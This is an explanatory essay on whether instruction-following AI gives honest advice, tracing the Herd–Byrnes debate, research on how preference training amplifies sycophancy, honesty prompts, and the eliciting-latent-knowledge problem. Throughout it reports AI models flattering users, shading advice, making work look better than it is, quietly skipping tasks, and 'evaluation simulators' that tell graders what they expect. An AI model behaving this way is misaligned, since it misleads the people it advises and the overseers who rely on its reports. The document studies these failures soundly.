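# Why an AI that follows instructions may still not give honest advice

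## What is the argument that obedient AI may not give honest advice?

An instruction-following AI is trained mainly to do what its principal tells it, rather than to act on values of its own. The principal is the person or group whose instructions the AI follows, such as a customer, the company that built the system or, in some forecasts, a government. The usual alternative is value alignment, in which developers try to give an AI good values and then let it act on them. Obedience is a more modest aim, and its supporters think it leaves more room for error. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on what AI systems should want, describes the goal as roughly to build systems that "follow our instructions in safe ways". It argues that this is more forgiving than building an AI whose long-term aims we must be happy to see it pursue to the limit.

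Obedience also seems to provide honest advice without extra work, since the principal can order the AI to tell the truth. Seth Herd and Steven Byrnes have debated how much that order would achieve when the truth is unwelcome, in an exchange that began in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Herd made the proposal, and Byrnes doubted it.

### Herd's proposal

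Herd worked in cognitive psychology and neuroscience for about two decades before turning to AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that agree with ours. On 15 May 2024 he published *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and keeps learning from experience. His post is therefore about machines that did not yet exist, not the chatbots of the time.

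He models such a machine on a very good employee. When first asked to prepare a report, this employee confirms which report it is, where the information will come from and when the work will be finished. Even if quite sure that the boss is longing for a holiday, the employee asks before arranging one. Herd calls this pattern "do what I mean and check". The AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, but it does not try to work out what they want deep down and deliver that instead.

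The procedure begins with the principal ordering the AI to tell the truth. She then questions it about how it understands itself and "the truth", and compares its answers with findings from interpretability methods (techniques for reading a model's internal workings). She tells the AI to check with her before it does anything consequential, and asks how it would interpret various commands. She repeats these steps as the AI becomes more capable, and frequently asks it for advice, including advice on how its own alignment could go wrong. Herd hopes that partial success will lead to further success, because an AI that mostly follows instructions and mostly understands what telling the truth means can help its makers find and fix what is still wrong with it. This takes time, and he assumes that months or years will pass between roughly human ability and something far beyond it.

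Herd lists many ways the plan could fail because of defects in the AI. It may not try to follow instructions, or may follow them only in some domains. It may answer questions dishonestly, or be unsure what it really wants and believes, as people often are. Worst, it may be deceptively aligned, appearing obedient while pursuing something else. Herd also worries about human foolishness, but he expects the AI to help with that if the people in charge have "the basic sense to ask for help." In a later follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he rates the approach as harder than he had first thought, but still counts the ability to instruct an AI to be honest among its four main strengths.

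### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, focusing on the algorithms of the brain, replied under the post in a forum comment of a few hundred words. Byrnes argues that something could happen, and in places that it probably would, but reports no data.

Byrnes worries that there may be a "conservation law for wisdom / folly / scout mindset". Scout mindset is the habit of trying to see things as they are, whether or not one likes them. In physics, a conserved quantity can move but its total never grows, and Byrnes suspects that ordering an AI to tell the truth will likewise create no wisdom in a person who had none. Taken literally, the law is too strong, because an AI can give people knowledge they lacked, and some of them will decide better for it. The more defensible claim is about motivation. If people do not deeply want to hear things they would rather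 not hear, an AI that follows their instructions is unlikely to change that.

He limits the worry to questions whose answers nobody can check easily and soon, such as which politician to elect or whether a given alignment method will keep working for a superintelligence. He also describes an AI that can recommend either the easy option or a hard, annoying one that is worth taking but goes against conventional wisdom and might make a person look foolish. The argument relies heavily on this limit. When an AI writes a faulty program, the program crashes and the user knows within seconds, so there is little to gain from false reassurance, but on a policy question a flatterer can look as good as a candid adviser for years.

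Suppose a founder has already decided to put her savings into a new venture. She asks an AI whether she should and says she wants the truth. Suppose also that a careful adviser with nothing to gain would tell her not to. If the AI finds a mistake in her cash forecast, she can confirm it in a minute. But she can't easily check its advice on whether to invest, because she won't learn how the venture turns out for several years, and even then the result might be due to luck.

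### Truthful, honest, sycophantic, shaded

People often use "truthful" and "honest" interchangeably, but being truthful means saying what is true, while being honest means saying what one believes without trying to mislead. An adviser who believes the founder's venture will thrive, and tells her so, is honest even if the advice turns out to be false.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that when people consulted chatbots about their dealings with others, the chatbots affirmed the users' behaviour even when it was harmful or illegal. Agreeing with the user is not sycophantic in itself, since the user may be right. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* explains the distinction with the example of a doctor, who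 serves the patient's health and not strictly the patient's preferences. On this account, an adviser with a similar duty considers the user's long-term interests, and an AI is sycophantic when it neglects that duty to tell users what they want to hear right now.

Shading is harder to catch. It means selecting, weighting or wording an answer so that it leans towards what the user wants to hear, whether or not any statement in it is false. The founder might receive four warm paragraphs on the strengths of her plan and a closing line saying that every new business carries some risk. Every sentence could be true, so an instruction to say nothing false would not stop the answer from misleading her about her chances.

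### Three ways to lose the advice

Byrnes describes three ways an obedient AI may fail to give honest advice, one in its training, one in its use and one in the market.

Training could lead an AI to give dishonest advice through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences as a score, and they adjust the AI so that its answers score higher. This method is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. But the score measures how much people approve of an answer, which mostly matches its accuracy when raters can check it and may not when they can't.

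Byrnes presumes that people will vote for the answers they want to hear, even when they asked for the truth, and that the AI will learn to give those answers. In the founder's case, the AI has learned from thousands of earlier votes that people with a plan like to hear that the plan is good. So it tells her to go ahead, and her request for the truth changes the tone of the answer more than its content.

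When people use an AI, the obstacle is rationalisation, which means finding a respectable reason to dismiss a conclusion they dislike for other reasons. For example, Byrnes suggests people could tell themselves that AIs are naturally good at questions with quick, clear answers and bad at other questions, because an AI would have had no way to learn to answer those. In this case, the founder's AI does tell her to keep her savings. She accepts its help with the spreadsheet but decides that a program cannot judge character, drive or the feel of a market, and she invests.

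Byrnes thinks that if one company sells an AI that tells people what they want to hear whenever there are no immediate consequences, and another sells an AI that tells hard truths, customers may pick the first. The founder has tried both and found the candid one discouraging, so she uses the other when she asks about her savings. If enough customers choose as she does, the candid AI may not be on sale when the next founder looks for advice.

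### What each route needs

The training route requires raters who reward welcome answers, a training method that passes their preference on to the AI, and an AI that still gives such answers to people who sincerely ask for the truth. Herd's design would weaken the second step, because he thinks it neither necessary nor wise to use reinforcement learning to make an AI want to follow instructions. In his follow-up, however, he accepts that obedience will probably be one of several aims trained into the AI.

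Some informal evidence supports the worry about grading. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that AI models are getting better at making their work seem good faster than at making it good, especially in hard-to-check domains, and attributes this mostly to how training grades such tasks. The post rests on personal experience, mostly with two older Claude models, and concerns long research and programming jobs rather than advice. One of its observations supports Herd. A model that had quietly skipped part of a job would typically admit it at once when the user asked whether it had followed the full instructions. Persistent questioning can therefore bring out a fact about the model's own work, but the founder's question involves no such plain fact for the model to admit.

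Rationalisation requires less. The user needs only the final say, which an instruction-following AI gives her by design, and a plausible excuse for dismissing its advice. Byrnes concedes that the excuse is sometimes a good reason, since AIs will not be omniscient and mistrusting them on certain matters "wouldn't be crazy". This makes rationalisation hard to guard against, because people can express prudent and wishful doubt in the same words. One test is whether the user doubts welcome advice as much as unwelcome advice. A founder who thinks that AIs cannot judge ventures should set aside a yes as readily as a no, and if she has heard that they tend to flatter, she should discount the yes rather than the no.

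The market route depends on buyers having a choice between AIs that differ noticeably in candour, preferring comfort, and facing consequences slowly enough that the comfortable product keeps its reputation in the meantime. It would no longer apply if people came to value a frank adviser as they value an accurate accountant.

Closing any one of the three routes leaves the other two open. Byrnes makes part of this point. He thinks that debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, and training on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and reality eventually settles the bets, might help a bit with the training problem but not with the other two. Even if such methods produced a perfectly honest AI, the founder could still explain its answer away or take her question to a competing AI. If she instead believed whatever her AI told her, she would no longer rationalise,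 but an AI that had learned to please would be more dangerous to her than before. If there were only one AI, it might still have learned to flatter, and she could still ignore it. For honest advice to change her mind, she has to be using a candid product, it has to give her the unwelcome answer, and she has to accept that answer. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article on AI tools that help people work out what is true, divides the problem in a similar way. It expects that building useful tools will eventually stop being the hard part, but that it will still be difficult to get people to trust the right ones and to keep the tools accurate in domains where accuracy is hard to verify.

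A founder's rationalisation and an AI's flattery can arise independently, but both come from a dislike of unwelcome news. Rationalisation depends only on the founder's character, but an AI can flatter her because other people dislike such news. Other people cast the votes that trained her AI and make most of the purchases that decide which AIs stay on sale. A founder with an excellent scout mindset could therefore still receive a flattering answer, suited to people less curious than she is. This makes the argument more pessimistic than its slogan, because the user's wisdom is not always enough to get honest advice.

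Byrnes has larger decisions in mind. He believes that defending the world against out-of-control AGI will take drastic, unpleasant and norm-violating actions, which a comfortable adviser would not recommend. He is therefore more drawn than Herd to AIs that have good values and act on them without being told to, though he says he is very uncertain and wants research on both kinds of AI. Herd replied that the people actually instructing the AI would be among the smarter people, and at least not among the most impulsive and foolish, though he did not claim to know whether that would be good enough.

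None of the three routes requires the AI to scheme. In two of them it may be entirely truthful, and the failure lies with people who ignore it or never buy it. On the training route, Byrnes remarks in an aside that an AI which tells people what they want to hear will still say that it is telling the truth, and will probably believe it too, if it is the type of AI that has beliefs. In another remark, which a correspondent quotes back to him in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, he describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear even if the model arguably "knows" that it is false. The difference matters for Herd's remedy. An AI that knows its flattery is false is disobeying the order to tell the truth, and questioning or interpretability might expose it. But repeating the order would not help if the AI believes its own flattery, because it is already obeying as well as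 it can.

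## How does training on human approval teach an AI to please?

Byrnes presumed that people vote for the answers they want to hear, and that training passes this preference on to the AI. Researchers have since examined both steps. They have also asked whether the votes cause the AI's tendency to please at all, because a language model usually goes through two other kinds of training before people vote on its answers. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train it to imitate example conversations between a user and a helpful assistant.

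### From votes to scores

Developers train the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a rater will pick. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being picked. That chance rises to 62% if A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, and to 88% if it is 2 higher.

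When developers train the AI towards higher scores, they also penalize it for straying from the model they started with. A number, β, sets how much the score counts relative to that penalty. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. This kind of training only shifts probability among answers the starting model could already have given, so the AI becomes more agreeable if agreeable answers tend to score well.

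### Do raters favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters favor answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's own views. They then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though its effect was modest, as no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%. Raters also favored truthful answers.

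Researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, comparing persuasive answers that agreed with the mistaken user against answers that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access showed a similar pattern, choosing the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging answers to someone else, so they were probably persuaded by the false answers rather than swayed by a wish to be flattered. Training could therefore reward pleasing answers even if every rater wanted the truth, as long as the raters could not check it.

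Those models are long out of date, and a newer analysis gives a weaker result. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with the user is often right, so they graded both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of votes from people in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

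The exceptions matter more for Byrnes's argument. When a user made a mistaken claim about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Byrnes's presumption is therefore too broad for raters in general, but it fits people voting on answers to their own questions about personal matters well. The founder who asks whether to invest her savings would be in much the same position if she voted on the answers she got.

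### When does training amplify agreement?

A small bias in the votes need not produce a small bias in the AI. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider the answers a starting model might give to a user who conveys a false view. They prove that training makes the model endorse the view more often exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for answers that endorse it than for answers that don't. Here β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and each answer is weighted by how likely the starting model is to give it.

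If every answer either endorses the view or doesn't, the result becomes a short formula:

new rate − old rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the false view, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among those answers, m₀ is the same average among the others, and Z is the average over all answers. If the starting model sometimes gives each kind of answer, everything except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so the sign of m₁ − m₀ determines whether endorsement rises or falls.

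Suppose the starting model endorses a false view 40% of the time, and each endorsement earns a reward of 1.0 while each correction earns 0.5. At β = 1, m₁ is about 2.72, m₀ about 1.65 and Z about 2.08, so the endorsement rate rises by 0.24 × 1.07 / 2.08, or about 12 points, to 52%. At β = 4 it reaches 83%. The Bradley–Terry model would assign a reward gap of 0.5 if raters chose the endorsing answer 62% of the time, so in this example a mild preference among raters is enough to raise the rate from 40% to 83%.

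The result depends heavily on where the model starts. With the same rewards, the formula gives these rates of endorsement:

| Before training | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% |
| 40% | 52% | 83% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |

In every row, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by the same factor, 1.65 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 4. If the model almost never endorses the user's view to begin with, this adds few percentage points to how often it does. Shapira and colleagues note that a starting model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is therefore nearly immune to learning to please. Endorsement rises most, in percentage points, when the model's answers are already split.

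This fits with Byrnes limiting his claim to hard-to-check questions, and adds a reason for the limit that he did not give. The model is likely to lack a settled answer to a question such as whether the founder's venture will succeed. The votes are least reliable on such questions, and the model has the least to keep it from shifting toward the answer people approve of.

The formula treats each message separately, but a real AI uses the same network for all of them. If it learns to agree on questions where it is uncertain, that habit could spread to questions where it began with a firm answer, so the near-immunity in the top row may be weaker in practice.

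How well a candid answer can score matters as much as how candid answers score on average. Suppose that endorsing answers still score 1.0, but three corrections in four score 0 and the fourth scores 2.0, so that corrections still average 0.5. Endorsement then rises only from 40% to 41% at β = 1, but falls to about 5% at β = 4, because the exponential gives the few high-scoring corrections more weight as β increases. The Claude 2 results suggest that explaining a correction is one way to raise its score, since explained corrections did far better than bare ones.

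### What bias in the votes is enough?

Shapira and colleagues also connect the rewards to the raters' votes. They pair each answer that endorses the false view with each answer that doesn't, and consider the probability q that a rater picks the first. They convert each q into log-odds, the logarithm of q / (1 − q), and average over the pairs. If the reward model's formula can fit the votes exactly, this average equals the mean reward of the endorsing answers minus the mean reward of the others. A positive average therefore means that gentle training, with a small β, will increase agreement with the false view. If the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as the raters' bias is large compared with the error.

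Training can make an AI less agreeable even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. If nine in ten endorsing answers win 60% of their comparisons against corrections, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%, endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds of winning is slightly below zero, however, so gentle training would make the AI a little less agreeable. Raters who strongly punish gross flattery can thus offset a widespread taste for mild flattery. Mild flattery would remain, though, because it still outscores corrections.

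Raters may favour a false answer because they find it kinder to the user, even when they know better, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also casts the vote, since that voter is sure to share the user's opinions. The large gap in Chatbot Arena on mistaken moral claims is consistent with this, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and voters, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

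### Do real reward models behave this way?

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the AI's first one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with three publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that sided with the user scored higher on average. The reward models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the larger ones did no better.

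The researchers then selected more strongly for reward by drawing more and more answers from a separate model and keeping whichever scored highest. On messages where the reward favoured agreement, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often. On the other messages they agreed less often, as the theory predicts. A model trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the fine-tuned model it came from.

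The 30–40% figure means that the truthful answer received the higher reward on most of these messages. The figure may also overstate the problem, because the model was told to be supportive when it wrote the agreeing answers, and the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone. On the other hand, all the questions had known answers. Raters and reward models would presumably find it harder to reward the truth about a policy or a business plan, though the experiment doesn't test that.

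Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that grades answers against written criteria, but this can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers trained copies of a small model to satisfy 20 such sets of criteria, and other copies to satisfy the opposite of each. The copies trained on the original criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and was still growing at step 1,000.

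Three points is a small effect, especially since the researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. But the result shows that training can reward flattery even if nobody wants it to. A developer who asks for warmth without saying when accuracy should take priority may also get some flattery.

The best-known failure outside the laboratory involved GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made the model sycophantic, and published a post-mortem. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as attributing the change to too much weight on short-term preference signals during training. This is close to the theory's prediction that an AI becomes more agreeable when training puts more weight on a signal that partly rewards agreement. However, a company's diagnosis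 of its own mistake is not a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show how sycophantic the model already was before the update.

### Is human approval really the cause?

Earlier studies disagree about whether base models, which have had no training on votes, are sycophantic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Jerry Wei and colleagues then found the same tendency in Google's larger base models, and found that instruction tuning strengthened it. But a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist repeated one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Studies from 2026 also disagree. One found that small base models abandoned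 about half their answers when challenged, while another concluded that base models barely give in.

Yao and colleagues suspected that these studies were measuring different things. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, covering base models and later stages of training. For each question, they measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of a wrong alternative, and how much of that lead disappeared when someone in the message claimed that the alternative was correct. The model switches to the alternative only if the claim wipes out the whole lead.

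Every base model gave some weight to such claims, and generally more to a professor's than to those of a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this order. The researchers compared base models with their released descendants on ten such rankings across four sets of questions, and the order matched in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this weight is a crude effect of wording, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Later training also made the models hold their answers more firmly, so a finished assistant could change its answer less often than its base model even if it gave the claim just as much weight.

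The results were different in conversation. When the user doubted a correct answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept it. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, most of the later models switched nearly as readily from answers they held firmly as from those they held loosely. This is a problem for the comforting part of the formula, since confidence in an answer did not stop these models from abandoning it once the user objected.

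Training after the base stage therefore does make models give in, but the votes may not be the only cause. Tülu 3 models gave in most to an objection that gave no reasons after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when they had only imitated example conversations, and training on preferences then reduced this. OLMo 2 models gave in more after each stage. The study covers only short exchanges with multiple-choice answers, mostly in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it can't show how a long piece of advice would change.

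Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, come closer to advice. They tested three families of small open models at each stage, using three different measures of sycophancy. One of these, ELEPHANT, uses open-ended requests for advice and posts about personal disputes, and counts how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. Its average scores, in per cent, were:

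| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all the increase had happened before preference training began. Across all three measures, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest late increases came when OLMo 3's developers rewarded it for answers that a program could verify, a stage that used no votes. Its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points.

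The ELEPHANT scores need careful interpretation, because an answer can comfort a user and still be accurate. But the pattern across training stages is hard to reconcile with the idea that human votes cause most of the tendency to please, at least in these models.

Yang and colleagues looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that was associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and from preference training scored about the same on average. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family all came from SFT. The measure may partly pick up cheerfulness, since the highest-scoring examples were full of words such as "pleased" and "glad".

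This doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause. Larger commercial models wrote a good part of the SFT examples, and those models had themselves been through preference training. A small model that imitates their conversations could inherit a tendency to please that came from human raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues say they can't trace this influence, but they found that in all three model families, the answers raters chose activated the agreement direction more than the answers they rejected.

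These results don't contradict the theorem, because it describes only how training on a reward changes a model, not how agreeable the model was before. If the reward favours agreement on some messages and correction on others, preference training should raise sycophancy in some tests and lower it in others, as it did. Its failure to remove sycophancy learned in earlier stages may be more telling. Sharma and colleagues made this point about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. A reward model that strongly discouraged flattery should have trained the sycophancy out, but the one used for Claude 2 didn't.

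Byrnes's conclusion holds up better than the explanation for it. Training does often produce an assistant that pleases, but in the small open models where outsiders can inspect every stage, most of the pleasing comes from imitating example conversations. A developer who recruited raters who care more about truth would improve the votes, but would do little about the thousands of examples in which the assistant is always delighted with the user.

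### How much do released models please?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 released models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. The researchers work for Meta, which made the two Llama models but none of the others. The newest Claude tested, 4.6, is no longer the latest. Each model answered 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a doubtful claim and invited the model to agree. A response counted against the model if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

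The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models near the bottom. This spread counts against the claim that training on approval inevitably makes an assistant flatter people, since preference training is now standard. Developers' choices evidently make a large difference, though we can't tell from the study which ones.

Adding a short profile of the user just before her message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. Many assistants now store such details about their users, so the founder's AI might flatter her more after months of conversation than on the first day.

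The result closest to Byrnes's "conservation law" is that the models agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. They did so 14.0% of the time on average when the user's message signalled that she was open to disagreement, and 34.2% when it signalled that she was not. Raters also preferred agreeable answers more strongly in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. The users and their messages were synthetic, and the AI that did the scoring knew how open each user was meant to be, which may have affected the size of the gap.

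## Would telling the AI to be truthful, or rewarding only correct answers, be enough?

A user who suspects her AI of flattery can tell it to be truthful, which is the first step in Herd's plan, but this works only if training has taught the AI to answer candidly when told to. Developers can go further and reward only correct answers, so that flattery is never rewarded, but this requires somebody to know which answers are correct.

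### What the request for truth comes to mean

A language model learns what people ordinarily mean by "tell me the truth" during pretraining, because the phrase is so common in its training text. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd estimates that 2024 language models already understood what people mean more than 90% of the time.

But people also say "be honest" when they are hoping for reassurance, and an AI can learn that use too. If it is then trained on human votes, and raters keep choosing the encouraging answer even when the user has asked for candour, the AI learns to respond to "be honest" with encouragement, perhaps in a franker tone. This training doesn't compare the answer with the facts, or with the AI's own estimate of them.

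With the formula from Shapira and colleagues, we can estimate how much asking for the truth would still help after preference training. Suppose that before training, a model endorses the founder's bad plan 40% of the time, but only 20% of the time when she asks for the truth. Suppose also that raters mildly favour endorsement in both cases, giving it a reward of 1.0 and a correction 0.5. Training at β = 4 then raises the two rates to 83% and 65%. The request still helps, but the trained model endorses the plan more often with the request than the untrained model did without it.

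If raters reversed their preference whenever they saw the request, scoring corrections 1.0 and endorsements 0.5, the 20% would fall to about 3%. The same request can therefore be nearly useless or very effective, depending on how raters scored the answers that followed it.

### Do honesty instructions work?

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared telling a model not to be sycophantic with rewording the user's message. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten matching claims. Some were plain statements, while others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of these models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement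 and similar faults.

Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Claims drew much more, especially when the user sounded certain and spoke in the first person. The researchers then tried several ways of handling the claims:

| How the model handled the claim | Estimated sycophancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Replied directly | 1.13 |
| Replied under an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Turned the claim into a question, then replied | 0.16 |
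| Replied to a question that another model had made from the claim | −0.55 |

These estimates are on a log-odds scale, so only the differences between them matter. The instruction cut the odds of scoring above any given level by nearly half, and the two-model arrangement cut them by about four-fifths.

In the two-model arrangement, the model that replies never receives the user's claim, so it has less information about what the user hopes to hear. The arrangement therefore doesn't rely on that model's candor. The founder can get some of this benefit by asking "Will this venture succeed?" instead of saying she is convinced it will. Rephrasing the question would help less if the AI remembered months of her enthusiasm.

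The study can't show that the answers became more accurate, because the researchers chose questions without clear answers. A question also gives the model less to agree with, which may explain some of the fall in the scores.

*SWAY* (2026) found direct instructions less dependable. Their effect varied widely between models, and in some they left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse. Prompting the models to reason about what the answer would be without the user's assumption brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them. On two sets of questions, however, Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against users who sounded committed to their view, and automatic disagreement is no more informative than automatic agreement.

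Worked examples also help. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes prompts that open with three or eight sample exchanges. The user suggests a wrong answer in some of them and a right one in others, and the model always answers correctly. These prompts reduced sycophancy by 13.4 percentage points on average and raised honesty by 11.7. The improvement was partial, but it fits the idea that models learn what a request calls for by seeing examples of how to answer it.

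### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Even if developers could ensure that every grade the AI receives in training is correct, they would still want it to answer questions that nobody can grade. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what an AI knows about things that the person questioning it cannot observe, and the problem is how to train the AI to report this knowledge honestly.

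An AI may know more than its questioner because it has more information, or because it draws better conclusions from the same information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its operator camera pictures and laser scanner readings. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret the laser readings, so the drone may have a much better estimate of how far away an object is.

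The main example is an AI weather reporter. It reads reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can grade an answer about the temperature by checking the report. They can't grade an answer about sunshine this way because no instrument recorded it, although the other measurements give clues.

Two different AIs could earn full marks on the questions that the developers can grade. One is an honest reporter, which gives its own best guess. The other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, works out what the evaluator would believe and says that. Suppose the AI has learned the local climate better than its developers have, and recognises a set of readings as typical of fog where they would assume sunshine. The honest reporter would say it was foggy, and the simulator would say it was sunny. The developers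 could not have told from the graded answers which of the two they had trained.

An honest reporter and a simulator can also give different answers about something the developers do measure. If the wind gauge jams after training and always shows "no wind", an honest reporter that knows about the fault will discount the reading. A simulator will keep reporting no wind for as long as the evaluator trusts the gauge.

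### What the theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the AI considers most likely to be true. Rewarding true answers can therefore encourage honesty even in an AI that makes mistakes. They compare such an AI to a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and earns a reward for each decision that a perfect video review later confirms. He does best by saying what he thinks is most likely, so he has no reason to be dishonest, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

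This fails if the reviewer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, because the AI then gets more reward by matching them. Friedl and colleagues prove that every AI that maximizes such a reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes may leave honesty as the best policy, because the AI can't anticipate them. But ordinary human feedback looks much like the predictable case. In Sharma and colleagues' study, raters chose persuasive errors over corrections more often as the misconceptions got harder, a pattern an AI could learn.

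The impossibility theorem concerns the more hopeful case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It assumes that the evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation outside training, and that the training method uses only behaviour and does not distinguish between AIs that perform equally well. Under these conditions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

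The proof relies on two strategies that produce the same behaviour throughout training, so both earn the highest possible reward. One gives the most likely answer, and the other, the simulator, gives the answer the evaluator would believe. Their answers differ only in situations that training never covered. A method that accepts any top-scoring AI therefore can't rule out the simulator, no matter how many answers it grades correctly.

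This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't give the probability that the method will fail. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which real training methods don't meet. They start from a particular pretrained network and find some solutions more easily than others. These tendencies could favour honesty, but they could also favour simulation, since a language model has been trained extensively to predict what people would say.

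In other respects, the theorem's assumptions make the developers' task easier. It assumes that they and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. It also covers only questions whose answer is a single value, such as whether the sun was shining. The founder's AI could pass this test of honesty by giving its best guess when she asks for one, and still slant the four paragraphs of advice around it.

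The theorem leaves developers several options. They could use interpretability methods to base feedback on what happens inside the AI as well as on what it says, and Herd's plan already includes such a step. They could also give evaluators better tools to observe more of what was previously latent. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Better tools reduce the number of questions on which an honest AI and a simulator could differ, although Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

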